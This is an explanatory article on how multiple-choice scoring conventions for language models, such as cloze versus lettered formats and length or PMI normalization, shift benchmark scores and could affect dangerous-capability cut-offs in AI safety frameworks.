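# How answer-scoring conventions change measured AI capabilities and dangerous-capability thresholds

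## How a language model's answers to a test are scored

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers put to a language model to measure what it can do. Most benchmarks for models without further training consist of multiple-choice questions. A language model only takes in text and returns probabilities for the text that might come next, so someone has to decide what counts as picking an option. A scoring convention is the full set of rules that turns a model's output on a question into right or wrong, including the prompt, the answer format and the grader.

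The scoring convention can greatly change a model's score. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) compares two conventions on the same grade-school science questions. GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022, scored 72.4% under one and 26.5% under the other, close to the score of about 25% expected from guessing among four options.

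AI companies also use test scores to help judge whether a new model has a dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards under their safety frameworks, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. If a scoring rule can change a score by tens of points, it might also change that judgement.

### One question in three formats

The questions in that comparison come from ARC-Easy, a collection of real school science questions. One item (a question together with any answer options) asks what Earth's core is mostly made of, and its options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for running such tests, uses this item to illustrate two formats.

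In cloze scoring, the prompt leaves the options out:

```
Question: Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?
Answer:
```

The evaluator adds the text of each option after "Answer:" in turn and records the probability the model gives it as a continuation. This produces four probabilities, for "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz", and the model gets the mark if "iron" has the highest. The model doesn't write an answer, and the prompt doesn't list the options, even though the question says "which of the following".

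Lettered scoring supplies the list:

```
(the same question line)
 A. basalt
 B. iron
 C. magma
 D. quartz
Answer:
```

Now the evaluator compares the probabilities of four letters instead of words like "iron" and "basalt". The model gets the mark if "B" is more probable than "A", "C" and "D", so it has to connect the right material with its label.

Free-answer scoring drops the options again, and for this item someone must first reword the question, perhaps like this:

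```
Question: What material makes up most of Earth's core?
Answer:
```

In a free-response test, the model writes its own answer, such as "Mostly iron, with some nickel", and a person, a program or a second model decides whether it agrees with the reference answer, "iron". The model has no options to choose from, so a blind guess no longer has the one-in-four chance of being right that it has on a four-option question.

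Cloze and lettered scoring both need the probability a model assigns to a piece of text. Models process text as tokens, which are often whole common words and sometimes fragments of rarer ones. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and different models often use different tokenizers. At each position, the model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To get the probability of an option with several tokens, the evaluator multiplies the probability of the first token by the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. These products get tiny, so evaluators add the natural logarithms of the probabilities instead. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, −4 means about 1.8%, and −9 means about 0.012%.

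As Biderman and colleagues describe it, the evaluator appends an answer option to the prompt, runs the model once over the whole text, and sums the log-probabilities of the option's tokens. A question with four options can therefore take four runs. Scoring only the option letters takes one run and no summing, because a letter is normally a single token.

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a hybrid method in which the prompt lists the options without labels and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the full option texts. Option length matters much less with this method because, as Gu and colleagues point out, once the first few tokens identify the option, the remaining tokens have a probability near one.

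### Where cloze scoring came from

OpenAI's researchers introduced the cloze format for multiple-choice questions in the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to predict text. In ordinary text, a question is much more often followed by its answer than by four labelled options and a single letter, and GPT-3 did far better without the letters. The researchers put several solved examples into the prompt, added the new question, and compared the likelihood of each possible completion. For two-way questions, they replaced labels such as 0 and 1 with words such as "False" and "True", which are more natural continuations.

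The lettered format also dates from 2020, when MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, listed its options with letters and scored the letter. Both formats have been used since, sometimes for the same benchmark under the same name.

Cloze scoring can't properly test options such as "none of the above" or "all of the above", because the prompt doesn't include the other options. If the fourth option had been "none of the above", the probability of those words after "Answer:" would reflect how often exam-like text continues that way, and would be the same whatever the other three options were. No arithmetic adjustment can fix this. Lettered scoring and the hybrid don't have this problem.

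### Four ways to rank the options

Even without such options, cloze scoring leaves a decision open. Every extra token multiplies in another number below one, so long options tend to come out less probable than short ones whatever their merits. Evaluators have several corrections for this. Write *q* for the prompt with the question, *a* for an option's text and *u* for a neutral prompt with no question in it, such as the bare word "Answer:". The evaluator computes one of these quantities for every option and takes the option with the highest value:

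- Raw: log P(*a* given *q*)
- Per token: log P(*a* given *q*) ÷ number of tokens in *a*
- Per character or byte: log P(*a* given *q*) ÷ number of characters or bytes in *a*
- PMI: log P(*a* given *q*) − log P(*a* given *u*)

Length normalization divides an option's score by its length in tokens, characters or bytes. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much the question raises the option's probability.

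Here is an invented example, with numbers chosen to make the rules disagree. The winner under each rule is in bold.

| Option | Log-probability after the question (raw) | Tokens | Characters | Log-probability without the question | Per token | Per character | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **−4** | 1 | 5 | −4.5 | −4.0 | −0.80 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −8 | 4 | 12 | −9 | **−2.0** | −0.67 | 1.0 |
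| 3 | −9 | 3 | 25 | −10 | −3.0 | **−0.36** | 1.0 |
| 4 | −7 | 2 | 10 | −12 | −3.5 | −0.70 | **5.0** |

Raw scoring picks option 1, per-token scoring picks option 2, per-character scoring picks option 3, and PMI scoring picks option 4, all from the same model output. If option 3 is the right answer, the model gets credit only under per-character scoring.

Raw scoring takes the probabilities as they come. That is fine when the options have the same length, and Gu and colleagues use it for yes-or-no questions, where each option is a single token. Elsewhere it favours short options, and option 1 has an obvious head start here with its single token. (A reader who goes to the literature may find the opposite. Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Metrics*, write that raw scoring favours longer options, but this must be a slip, since a sum of negative numbers only falls as it gets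 more terms.)

Dividing an option's log-probability by its number of tokens removes the penalty on length, and OpenAI's researchers did this for most tasks in the GPT-3 paper. But it also favors options that contain easily predicted tokens. For example, the second half of a long name is often nearly certain given the first half, which raises the option's average.

Dividing by the number of tokens also makes the result depend on the tokenizer. A second model could give every option in the table the same log-probability as the first but split option 2 into two tokens instead of four. The per-token value of option 2 would then drop from −2 to −4, and option 3 would win with −3. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a post by the research group behind the widely used LM Evaluation Harness, gives this dependence as the reason the program does not report per-token scores.

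Gu and colleagues find the objection irrelevant because normalization only has to rank the options of one question within one model, where the tokenizer never changes. That is true, but people run benchmarks largely to compare models, and in the example two models with identical probabilities for every option would get different marks. A better reply to the objection is that the problem may seldom matter, because Gu and colleagues also report only minor differences between per-token and per-character scoring when the answers are fairly long or similar in length.

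Dividing by characters or bytes removes the tokenizer from the calculation, because "iron" has four letters for every model. The two counts are the same for plain English text. A Russian letter takes two bytes and a Chinese character usually takes three, but this affects the ranking only if the options for one question mix scripts. Dividing this way also introduces a bias toward long options whose extra characters lower their probability only slightly. Option 3 scores highest because its 25 characters take only three tokens.

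The effect is easiest to see with "yes" and "no". If a model gives "no" a probability of 50% and "yes" 45%, their log-probabilities are −0.69 and −0.80. Dividing each by the number of letters in the word gives −0.35 for "no" and −0.27 for "yes". "Yes" then has the higher score and counts as the model's answer, because it is the longer word. Gu and colleagues noticed that some models score slightly better on a yes-or-no benchmark this way, and rightly call it an accident.

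PMI addresses a different problem, which is that a model may give the right answer a low probability because of how it is worded. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a question about what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A person would pick the whirlpool bath. But a language model spreads its probability over every possible text, and most of what it gives to sensible answers goes to "bathtub", which isn't an option. "Whirlpool bath" gets little because it is a rare phrase. In another example, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" first when the same correct answer is written as "U.S. of A."

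Subtracting the log-probability that the model assigns to the option without the question cancels most of this handicap. It also cancels much of the length penalty, since a long option is improbable with or without the question. In the table, adding the question multiplies the probability of option 4 by about 150 and that of option 1 by less than two.

PMI can select an answer the model would almost never give. Option 4 has less than one chance in a thousand, and option 1 is about twenty times as probable. The result also depends on the neutral prompt. Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of an option's probability with no context at all "vary wildly", so they used the end of the actual prompt instead, such as "because" for "The bar closed because". The GPT-3 researchers used "Answer: " or "A: ". If another neutral prompt had given option 4 a log-probability of −7.5 instead of −12,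 its PMI would be 0.5 and it would tie for last.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) notes that the ratio behind PMI is not a proper probability, and that turning it into one would require summing over all possible texts. It also notes that models are generally poorly calibrated on very improbable tokens, where PMI makes its largest corrections. PMI also requires an extra run of the model for each option.

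Each rule corrects one distortion and introduces another, and the rule that gives the highest score varies by benchmark. The GPT-3 researchers switched to PMI for three datasets because it scored better on development questions, and EleutherAI could find no other justification in the paper. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) computed scores under three normalizations and kept the highest, which is in effect a fifth rule.

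Scoring practice still varies, even within a single evaluation. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) scored story endings per token, passages with questions by letter, and hallucination tests per byte.

### The rest of the convention

Papers mention answer format and normalization more often than other scoring choices. The others can matter just as much, but many papers leave them out.

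Evaluators first choose how to word the prompt. Some write "Question:" and others "Q:", some label the options "A." and others "(A)", and some add a line of instructions. Spacing also matters, because most tokenizers treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as two different tokens. A model may therefore see one "B" token in the list of options and be scored on a different "B" token. Gu and colleagues put a space before every label to make the two match.

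Many evaluators also put worked examples, which are solved questions, before the real one. Published results on the ARC-Challenge benchmark use anywhere from zero to 25 of them. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed in *Calibrate Before Use* that changing the prompt's format, the choice of examples or their order could take GPT-3 from near chance to near the best results of the time. They traced this to a bias toward certain answers, such as those that appear near the end of the prompt. Gu and colleagues use five examples, picked by hand so that the right answers don't all fall on the same letter.

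Option order matters when the prompt lists the options. Some models, especially weak ones, tend to pick a particular label, such as B, so their scores depend on how often that label is correct. An evaluator can run every question several times with the options rotated and average the results, but this takes several times as much compute. Pure cloze scoring avoids the problem because the prompt doesn't list the options.

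Two evaluators can agree on all of this and still use different methods to determine which letter the model chose. Pimentel and colleagues describe how OpenCompass, an open-source evaluation program, compares only the probabilities of the permitted letters. HELM, a program from Stanford University, lets the model generate text and checks it against the right answer. Suppose a model puts 50% on the word "The", 20% on "B" and 10% on each of the other letters, and B is right. OpenCompass would mark the model correct because B is the most probable letter, while HELM would mark it wrong because its answer begins with "The".

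When a model writes out its answer, the evaluator has to find the answer in the text, usually with a program that searches for a pattern such as a letter after the word "answer". The program can miss an answer laid out in an unexpected way. Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues (2025) note in *Evalita-LLM*, a set of Italian tests, that a model may also answer correctly and then continue into irrelevant text, which lowers its score unless the evaluator has told it where to stop. Biderman and colleagues warn that unless the extraction code and the model's outputs are public, outsiders can hardly tell whether a model got the answer wrong or only the format.

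The last step is grading the answers, which is hard because the same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models. Biderman and colleagues call this the "Key Problem" of evaluation. Requiring an exact match is quick and repeatable but rejects good paraphrases. Using a second model as the grader allows for paraphrases, but that model makes errors of its own. Human experts also make mistakes, and they are slow and expensive. Multiple choice is popular largely because it avoids this problem.

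Evaluators can't always choose among these methods. Cloze scoring requires log-probabilities, which many companies don't release for the models they sell access to. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) tests models on advanced mathematics questions with three options each. It ranks the options by length-normalized log-likelihood for open models and uses the generated text for closed ones. A gap between an open and a closed model on that test may therefore reflect the models, the scoring conventions or both.

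Qian and colleagues count eight of these choices in a typical setup, including how to rescale scores and how to average them over tasks. They evaluated the same six small Norwegian models under two complete setups. One used cloze scoring without normalization and counted right answers. The other used lettered scoring, recorded the probability of the right answer, and rescaled and averaged the results differently. The rankings were largely reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.6, so the setups disagreed about the order of 12 of the 15 pairs of models. The model that came top in the first setup came last in the second. Because so many things changed at once, we can't tell how much of the reversal is due to the answer format, but a competent team might have chosen either setup.

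Biderman and colleagues observe that people use these scores to decide whether a model is fit for release or needs special rules. They insist that the right conclusions are "informed by" the scores, not "constituted by" them. AI safety has separate terms for the conclusion and the score.

A capability threshold is a safety framework's description, usually in words, of an ability that calls for stronger safeguards. A cut-off is a score on a particular test, under a particular scoring convention, that evaluators treat as a sign that a model may be near or past such a threshold.

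## The case for treating score differences as errors that a standard can remove

A trained model is a fixed set of numbers. If nobody has retrained it and its test score drops by 15 points from one evaluation to the next, its capabilities are the same and someone has changed the evaluation procedure. On this view, gaps between scoring conventions are procedural errors that will disappear once everyone follows the same documented procedure.

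On this view, a standard can remove score differences even if no convention is uniquely right. Water boils at 100°C at sea level and at about 93°C at an altitude of 2,000 metres, so chemists state the pressure when they report a boiling point. A score such as "64% on MMLU" is likewise incomplete without the prompt, the answer format and the rule for picking an answer. A safety team that accepted this would write the whole scoring convention into each threshold, so that switching evaluation programs could not move a model across it.

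### One benchmark, three programs

A 2023 episode supports this view. Users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores there than in Meta's paper. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post by Hugging Face, which ran the ranking, compares three programs on the same questions.

All three show the model five worked examples and then a question with four lettered options. The wording differs slightly. For instance, only one program puts "Choices:" before the options. The bigger difference is in what counts as the model's answer:

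- The original code, by MMLU's creators at Berkeley, compares the probabilities of the four letters and ignores every other token.
- HELM lets the model write and gives the mark only if it writes the right letter.
- The LM Evaluation Harness, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the full answers.

| Model | Original code (%) | HELM (%) | Harness, January 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
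| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B scored about 15 points lower in the harness than in the original code, while Falcon-40B lost only 3 and overtook it. Falcon-40B rose from third of the eight models to first. Three of the weakest models scored higher in the harness. GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, rose from near chance when scored on letters to 33.3% when scored without them.

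The weak models gained because ranking answer texts doesn't require them to name a letter. When Biderman and colleagues read GPT-NeoX's replies to lettered prompts, they found that it was failing to follow the format. The stronger models could already use letters, and for them the harness probably brought back distortions that letters avoid. Answer texts vary in length and in how common their wording is, while the four letters are equally long and roughly equally common. An option that opens with a common word has an advantage even when the prompt lists all four options.

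Hugging Face describes the harness as scoring the letter followed by the text, as in "C. The second pharyngeal arch", while Biderman and colleagues, who maintain the harness, describe it as scoring the text alone. Their description fits the numbers better. Given "C", a model could predict the rest of the line with near certainty by copying it from the prompt, so scoring the letter and text together should give almost the same result as scoring the letter alone.

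HELM and the original code mostly agree, because after five worked examples a model nearly always answers with a letter. With identical prompts, a model couldn't score higher in HELM, since a letter that is more probable than every other token is also more probable than the other three letters. But Falcon-40B scored 1.3 points higher in HELM and Falcon-7B scored 2.4 points higher, so something else must have raised their scores, most likely the wording of the prompt or the order of the worked examples.

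As Hugging Face points out, a team that had reproduced LLaMA-65B perfectly and tested it in the harness would have seen a score far below the published one and assumed its training had gone wrong. As the view predicts, the fix did not require changing any model. Volunteers rewrote the harness's MMLU task to match the original code, and Hugging Face began to rerun the leaderboard.

The companies' own reports had similar problems. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) describes how Google compared Gemini Ultra's score of 90.0%, obtained with an elaborate prompting method, with a GPT-4 score from the ordinary five-example prompt. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below the 86.4% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4.

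Mai and Liang then ran 25 models through HELM with a standard prompt. For 16 of the 17 models with open weights, the result was within two points of the developer's figure. All eight closed models scored 1.4 to 5.0 points lower than their developers had reported. The developers may have picked procedures that raised their scores, but a uniform prompt may also suit closed chat models badly, and there were signs of this with Anthropic's models. Claude 3 replied in full sentences until Mai and Liang told it to answer with a single letter, and Anthropic's interface rejected the standard prompt for Claude 2.

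### What OLMES fixes

Gu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington designed OLMES to settle all such choices in advance for base models. They developed it using ten multiple-choice benchmarks and 15 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

Their opening example is ARC-Challenge, the harder companion to ARC-Easy. Five published sources gave Llama 2 13B scores ranging from 48.8% to 67.6%. The Hugging Face leaderboard, which used cloze scoring for this test, gave Llama 2 13B 59.4% and the newer Llama 3 8B 60.2%. Meta used lettered scoring and reported 67.6% and 78.6%. Both sources used 25 worked examples, so both sets of results could be labelled "25-shot ARC-Challenge". Someone who saw only the leaderboard would conclude that Meta had made little progress, while Meta's figures show a gain of 11 points.

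Readers often can't tell from the documentation which format a developer used. Gu and colleagues list the ARC-Challenge score in the Mistral 7B paper as cloze, with a question mark, but Biderman and colleagues believe Mistral used letters.

OLMES specifies the exact prompt, the worked examples, the normalization rule for each benchmark and how to average MMLU's 57 subjects. For any other benchmark with more than 1,500 questions, it uses a fixed random sample of 1,000. It requires evaluators to run both cloze and lettered scoring and report the better result.

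This rule matters because weak and strong models need different formats. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest models scored close to chance when answering by letter but clearly above chance with cloze scoring. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze, so a cloze-only standard would have made its error rate look almost five times as high. Newer models show the same pattern. *Punching Above Their Weight* (Sood and Savelka, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 90.0% on the same benchmark by letter and 55.1% by the probability of the answer text, while the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B scored slightly higher by text (31.7%) than by letter (27.6%).

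The format that gives a model its higher score can change during training. Gu and colleagues tracked the MMLU scores of OLMo-7B-0424, one of Ai2's own models, as it trained. Its cloze score was above chance early on, while its lettered score stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens. The lettered score then rose past the cloze score, which levelled off.

Gu and colleagues also checked whether their more arbitrary choices mattered. For five models and three benchmarks, they changed the punctuation and the word "Answer", swapped three of the five worked examples, or did both. Averaging over all the versions moved a score by at most 1.4 points, which is good evidence that an OLMES score is stable under small changes to the prompt. However, these changes all stayed within OLMES's guidelines, and none changed the answer format.

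### Which normalization rule wins

For cloze scoring, Gu and colleagues tried four ways of ranking the options on every benchmark. The table shows the 15 models' average accuracy under each, with OLMES's chosen rule in bold. The last column counts the models for which that rule gave the best score.

| Benchmark | Raw | Per character | Per token | PMI | Models won, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
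| ARC-Challenge (science) | 43.7 | 47.3 | 46.4 | **49.0** | 10 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 77.0 | **78.7** | 76.5 | 70.0 | 13 |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | **77.4** | 77.8 | 77.4 | 70.5 | 7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.6 | 67.6 | 65.3 | **68.4** | 8 |
| HellaSwag (continue a passage) | 57.5 | **74.5** | 73.0 | 61.2 | 15 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 39.5 | **42.2** | 41.9 | 42.2 | 7 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.0 | 42.5 | 44.2 | **54.1** | 15 |
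| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.8 | **77.6** | 77.3 | 64.1 | 7 |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 51.5 | **57.4** | 56.2 | 53.0 | 13 |

The tenth benchmark, WinoGrande, is missing because normalization can't affect it. The scored passage is the same for every option, and only the text before it changes.

No scoring rule is best on every benchmark. PMI gives scores 21 points higher than raw scoring on OpenBookQA but almost 13 points lower on PIQA. Gu and colleagues adopted PMI for the three benchmarks whose answers tend to have unusual wording. On MMLU, PMI did best for eight models and per-character scoring for seven, and they chose per-character scoring because it takes less computation. They kept raw scoring on BoolQ because per-character scoring's small lead came from the extra letter in "yes".

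Using one fixed rule for each benchmark usually lowers a model's score by less than a point compared with its own best rule, but the loss can be larger. Llama 3 8B would score 4.3 points higher on CommonsenseQA with per-character scoring. The best rule may also change as models improve. PMI gave the highest ARC-Challenge score for ten models, but only one of them was among the five strongest. Qian and colleagues compared rules by how clearly scores stood out from chance. PMI did best in 66% of comparisons for models with 2 billion parameters, but in only 17% for models with 7 to 9 billion.

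Omitting length normalization can change which answer format seems better. Sood and Savelka ranked answer texts by their raw log-probability, and Qwen3-8B scored 55.2% on HellaSwag this way, compared with 80.1% when scored by answer letter. Gu and colleagues also ranked answer texts, a method called cloze scoring, but divided each log-probability by the answer's length, which raised scores by 17 points on average. Even their strongest models did at least as well on HellaSwag with cloze scoring as with letter scoring. The lack of length normalization probably explains a good part of Qwen3-8B's gap.

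Normalization can also overcorrect. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) tests whether models prefer the right verb form, sometimes with a singular verb that takes two tokens and a plural that takes one. In those cases, dividing by the number of tokens made the singular score higher every time after early training. Suppose the singular's tokens have log-probabilities of −4 and −0.1, because the second is almost certain given the first. Their total of −4.1 is lower than the score of a one-token plural at −3, but their average of −2.05 is higher. Dividing by bytes isn't always safe either. Magnini and colleagues found that it lowered most models' scores on one Italian task with slight differences in answer length.

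### Standards in use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use OLMES, in whole or in part. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) follows OLMES's choice of normalization for the eight benchmarks that need one. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on a small model with a fully public training record, applies the better-of-two rule to the ten-benchmark average. To save computing time, it uses only answer letters for its separate MMLU result and held-out multiple-choice tests.

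Ai2 has since moved to a larger collection, OlmoBaseEval, which has 43 tasks. *Olmo 3* (2025) introduced it, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) used it again. The main part of the collection assigns each task one format for every model. For example, ARC uses letters, while HellaSwag ranks answer texts. A separate "easy" set for small experimental models uses bits per byte instead of marking answers right or wrong. Bits per byte is the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. It can improve gradually long before the correct answer becomes more probable than the wrong ones.

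The Olmo 3 developers built the easy set after testing 25 small OLMo 2 models and 70 outside models to see which tests and measures gave a useful signal at each scale. They studied noise separately, using the last 50 saved versions of an earlier model and ten outside models. After that study, they dropped BoolQ because models kept switching between its more common and less common answers. They also replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where they could. Gu and colleagues had defended such samples, arguing that other sources of variation would outweigh the gain from more questions, and wrote that they didn't expect to revise their recommendations any time soon.

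OlmoBaseEval also includes multiple-choice versions of five tests that normally call for a written answer. On CoQA, a reading test, Gemma 3 27B scored 95.8% with answer options and 12.4% without them, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 95.1% and 73.9%. Gemma is very unlikely to be that bad at reading, so the 12.4% probably has a lot to do with how it words its answers. OlmoBaseEval reports the two versions under separate task names, which keeps these differences visible instead of removing them.

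The other main reference point is the LM Evaluation Harness. Biderman and colleagues describe it as neutral about which benchmarks people should run but opinionated about how to run them. They pick the default procedure for a benchmark in this order:

1. the procedure that people who train language models agree on
2. a clear official implementation
3. the procedure that people who evaluate models agree on
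4. their own preference among the common implementations

They put model developers first partly because developers are hard to influence and many users will copy them anyway. They also think developers tend to know the most productive ways to test the newest models. These are sensible reasons for a convention, but the first two are about what people will adopt, and only the last is about what a test measures.

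The harness's defaults also change between versions. Version 0.4.6 altered how it joins prompts and answers for chat models, which EleutherAI listed as a backwards-incompatible change that particularly affects multiple-choice tasks. EleutherAI's *lm-eval v0.4.9.1 Release Notes* (2025) warn that more such changes may follow. In a May release, EleutherAI (2026) blocked the "thinking" mode of reasoning models in tasks that score the probability of an answer, which read that probability straight after the prompt and so leave the model no room to reason first. A score from the harness therefore needs a version number, as would any cut-off that relied on it.

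Companies add their own variants. NVIDIA's *lm evaluation harness* page lists a standard version of ARC-Challenge and one for chat models, along with in-house versions of RACE, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande.

The two main efforts disagree on how to average MMLU scores. Biderman and colleagues regard the average over all questions as correct because the official code computes it that way, and they warn that the choice can shift a result by several points. OLMES follows Meta and averages the 57 subject scores instead. The two averages differed by at most 1.6 points for the 15 models Gu and colleagues tested.

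### Whether a repeatable score is a valid one

A standard can make scores repeatable. *OPEN-1B* reran Ai2's OLMo 2 1B on MMLU and got exactly the published score of 26.9%. But that score reveals very little about what the model knows, because guessing gives about 25%. Gu and colleagues had already found lettered scores near that level for several other models of about this size, though not for all. An earlier Ai2 model with 1 billion parameters, for example, scored 26.6% on MMLU with letters and 33.4% with cloze.

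Biderman and colleagues consider what would have happened if the GPT-3 paper had made lettered scoring the norm. GPT-NeoX-20B would have looked no better than guessing on ARC-Easy, and every laboratory would have got the same result. The model's developers say they might well have decided that their training data was worthless and wasted a lot of staff and computing time on the wrong problem. Similarly, if the standard format for a test of dangerous knowledge were one that a model couldn't handle, every evaluator would get the same reassuringly low score.

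OLMES guards against this by reporting the better of two formats, and a version of that rule can be defended separately in safety work. But the higher score isn't always the correct one. A scoring rule can raise a score by removing an obstacle unrelated to the subject, such as the need to answer with a letter, or by adding help unrelated to the subject, such as favouring "yes" over "no" because it has more letters. The scores alone don't show which of these happened. Gu and colleagues could reject the gain on BoolQ because they understood its cause.

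Taking the better score also mixes two scales. On ARC-Challenge, OLMES reports the cloze score for Llama 2 7B (54.2%) and the lettered score for Llama 2 13B (67.3%), a gap of 13 points. The gap is 2 points if both models are scored with cloze and almost 15 if both are scored with letters. Treating the 13 points as a difference in scientific knowledge assumes that a point of cloze accuracy and a point of lettered accuracy represent the same amount of knowledge, which OLMES does not test.

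Qian and colleagues criticize OLMES for choosing its rules by convention and by the accuracy they produce. They argue that a good setup should instead give scores that rise steadily during training, exceed chance by a wide margin relative to the noise, and rank models in much the same order from one saved version to the next. They tested setups on 26 models with 2 billion parameters, and then on three models with 7 to 9 billion.

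Cloze scoring won 76% of its comparisons with other formats for the small models and 61% for the larger ones, while lettered scoring won 20% and 38%. The rankings of setups at the two sizes were only moderately correlated, with rank correlations between 0.30 and 0.66 depending on the language. So a standard that works well for small models may need revision for large ones, although three larger models are too few to be sure.

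These criteria are better than picking the setup with the highest scores, because a rule that inflates scores erratically can do poorly on them. But they don't establish what a test measures. A setup that mostly measured a model's familiarity with exam-style text could still produce scores that rise smoothly, stay far above chance and rank models consistently. Qian and colleagues accept this, and write that there is "no ground truth" for which setup is best during training.

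People can also tune models to a popular standard. Biderman and colleagues report that people fine-tuned models to match the Open LLM Leaderboard's answer format, down to the separator tokens in particular versions of the harness. Scores rose without a corresponding improvement in ability, even though everyone followed the same procedure.

The strongest objection to this view comes from the reasons Gu and colleagues give for running both formats. They describe answering by letter as a skill that some models "have not yet acquired". If that is right, part of the gap between the two scores reflects what the model can do, and a standard that removed the gap would also remove that information.

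## The case that each answer format tests a different ability

If a model can lack the skill of answering by letter, a lettered score measures that skill along with knowledge of the subject. The second view of score differences is that every format tests a different ability. Lettered scoring tests whether a model can recognize the right answer in a list and name its label. Cloze scoring tests whether it gives the right answer's text a high probability, and free-answer scoring tests whether it can produce the answer itself. Similarly, a person who can't recall the capital of Australia may still pick Canberra from a list of four cities, without either test being faulty.

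On this view, scores in different formats aren't interchangeable, even if a standard can make each one repeatable. A safety team would first have to decide which ability a capability threshold describes. If the team is worried that someone will ask a model how to fix a failed laboratory procedure, the model has to produce the answer itself, because that person has no multiple-choice options to give it.

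### Lettered and cloze scores for 22 models

*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared lettered and cloze scoring on 22 open models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families, with 0.6 billion to 24 billion parameters. Half were base models and half had further training. Each model was tested on eight benchmarks in both formats, with no worked examples in the prompt and again with up to ten. The cloze score was each option's log-probability divided by its number of tokens.

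The table gives average accuracy without worked examples, and the gap between the formats both with no examples and with ten. A positive gap means lettered scoring was higher. The last column comes from averaging the per-model scores that Lee and colleagues publish.

| Benchmark | Lettered (%) | Cloze (%) | Gap, no examples | Gap, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 89.1 | 62.6 | +26.5 | +9.2 |
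| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 | +36.3 | +24.8 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 | +23.5 | +17.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5 | 43.9 | +29.6 | +30.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4 | 39.7 | +29.7 | +3.7 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 | −36.4 | −7.8 |
| PIQA | 60.3 | 78.0 | −17.8 | −0.3 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1 | 65.6 | −7.5 | −4.3 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern to the type of question. In the first five benchmarks, many questions require the model to compare the options. One OpenBookQA question asks, "Poison causes harm to which of the following?" and offers a tree, a robot, a house and a car. Without the list, "people" would be a good answer, and nothing in the question points to a tree. The last three benchmarks mostly ask for the best way to continue or complete a text. Language models are trained to continue text, and a single letter is an unusual continuation of a story.

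This explanation fits the averages, but it failed a more direct test. The researchers used grammatical rules to label 200 training questions from each benchmark. They assigned unfinished passages and sentences with a blank to cloze scoring, and "which" questions and commands such as "solve the equation" to lettered scoring. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to choose the format for every test question. If the type of question determined the better format, choosing a format for each question should have scored at least as well as using one format for a whole benchmark. Instead, scores fell by an average of 7.9 points on MMLU and 17.0 on OpenBookQA, and none of the 22 models improved on either.

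A second classifier, trained on the models' own results, beat the better single format by 5.7 points on HellaSwag and 7.4 on PIQA. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that fixed formats underestimate models. But the classifier's input included the position of the right answer, which could produce the gain by itself. Suppose a model picks the same letter for every HellaSwag question. It is right a quarter of the time, and a classifier given the right answer's position can send exactly those questions to lettered scoring and the rest to cloze scoring. Llama 3.2 1B scored 62.7% on HellaSwag with cloze scoring, so this method would raise its score to 25% + 75% × 62.7%, or about 72%. The reported score is 71.8%. On PIQA, which has two options per question, the same calculation gives 88.3%, and the reported score is 88.4%. These gains are therefore poor evidence that fixed formats underestimate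 models.

Lee and colleagues conclude that up to ten worked examples narrow the gaps without removing the mismatch. That is right overall, but the gap nearly vanished on PIQA and didn't shrink at all on OpenBookQA.

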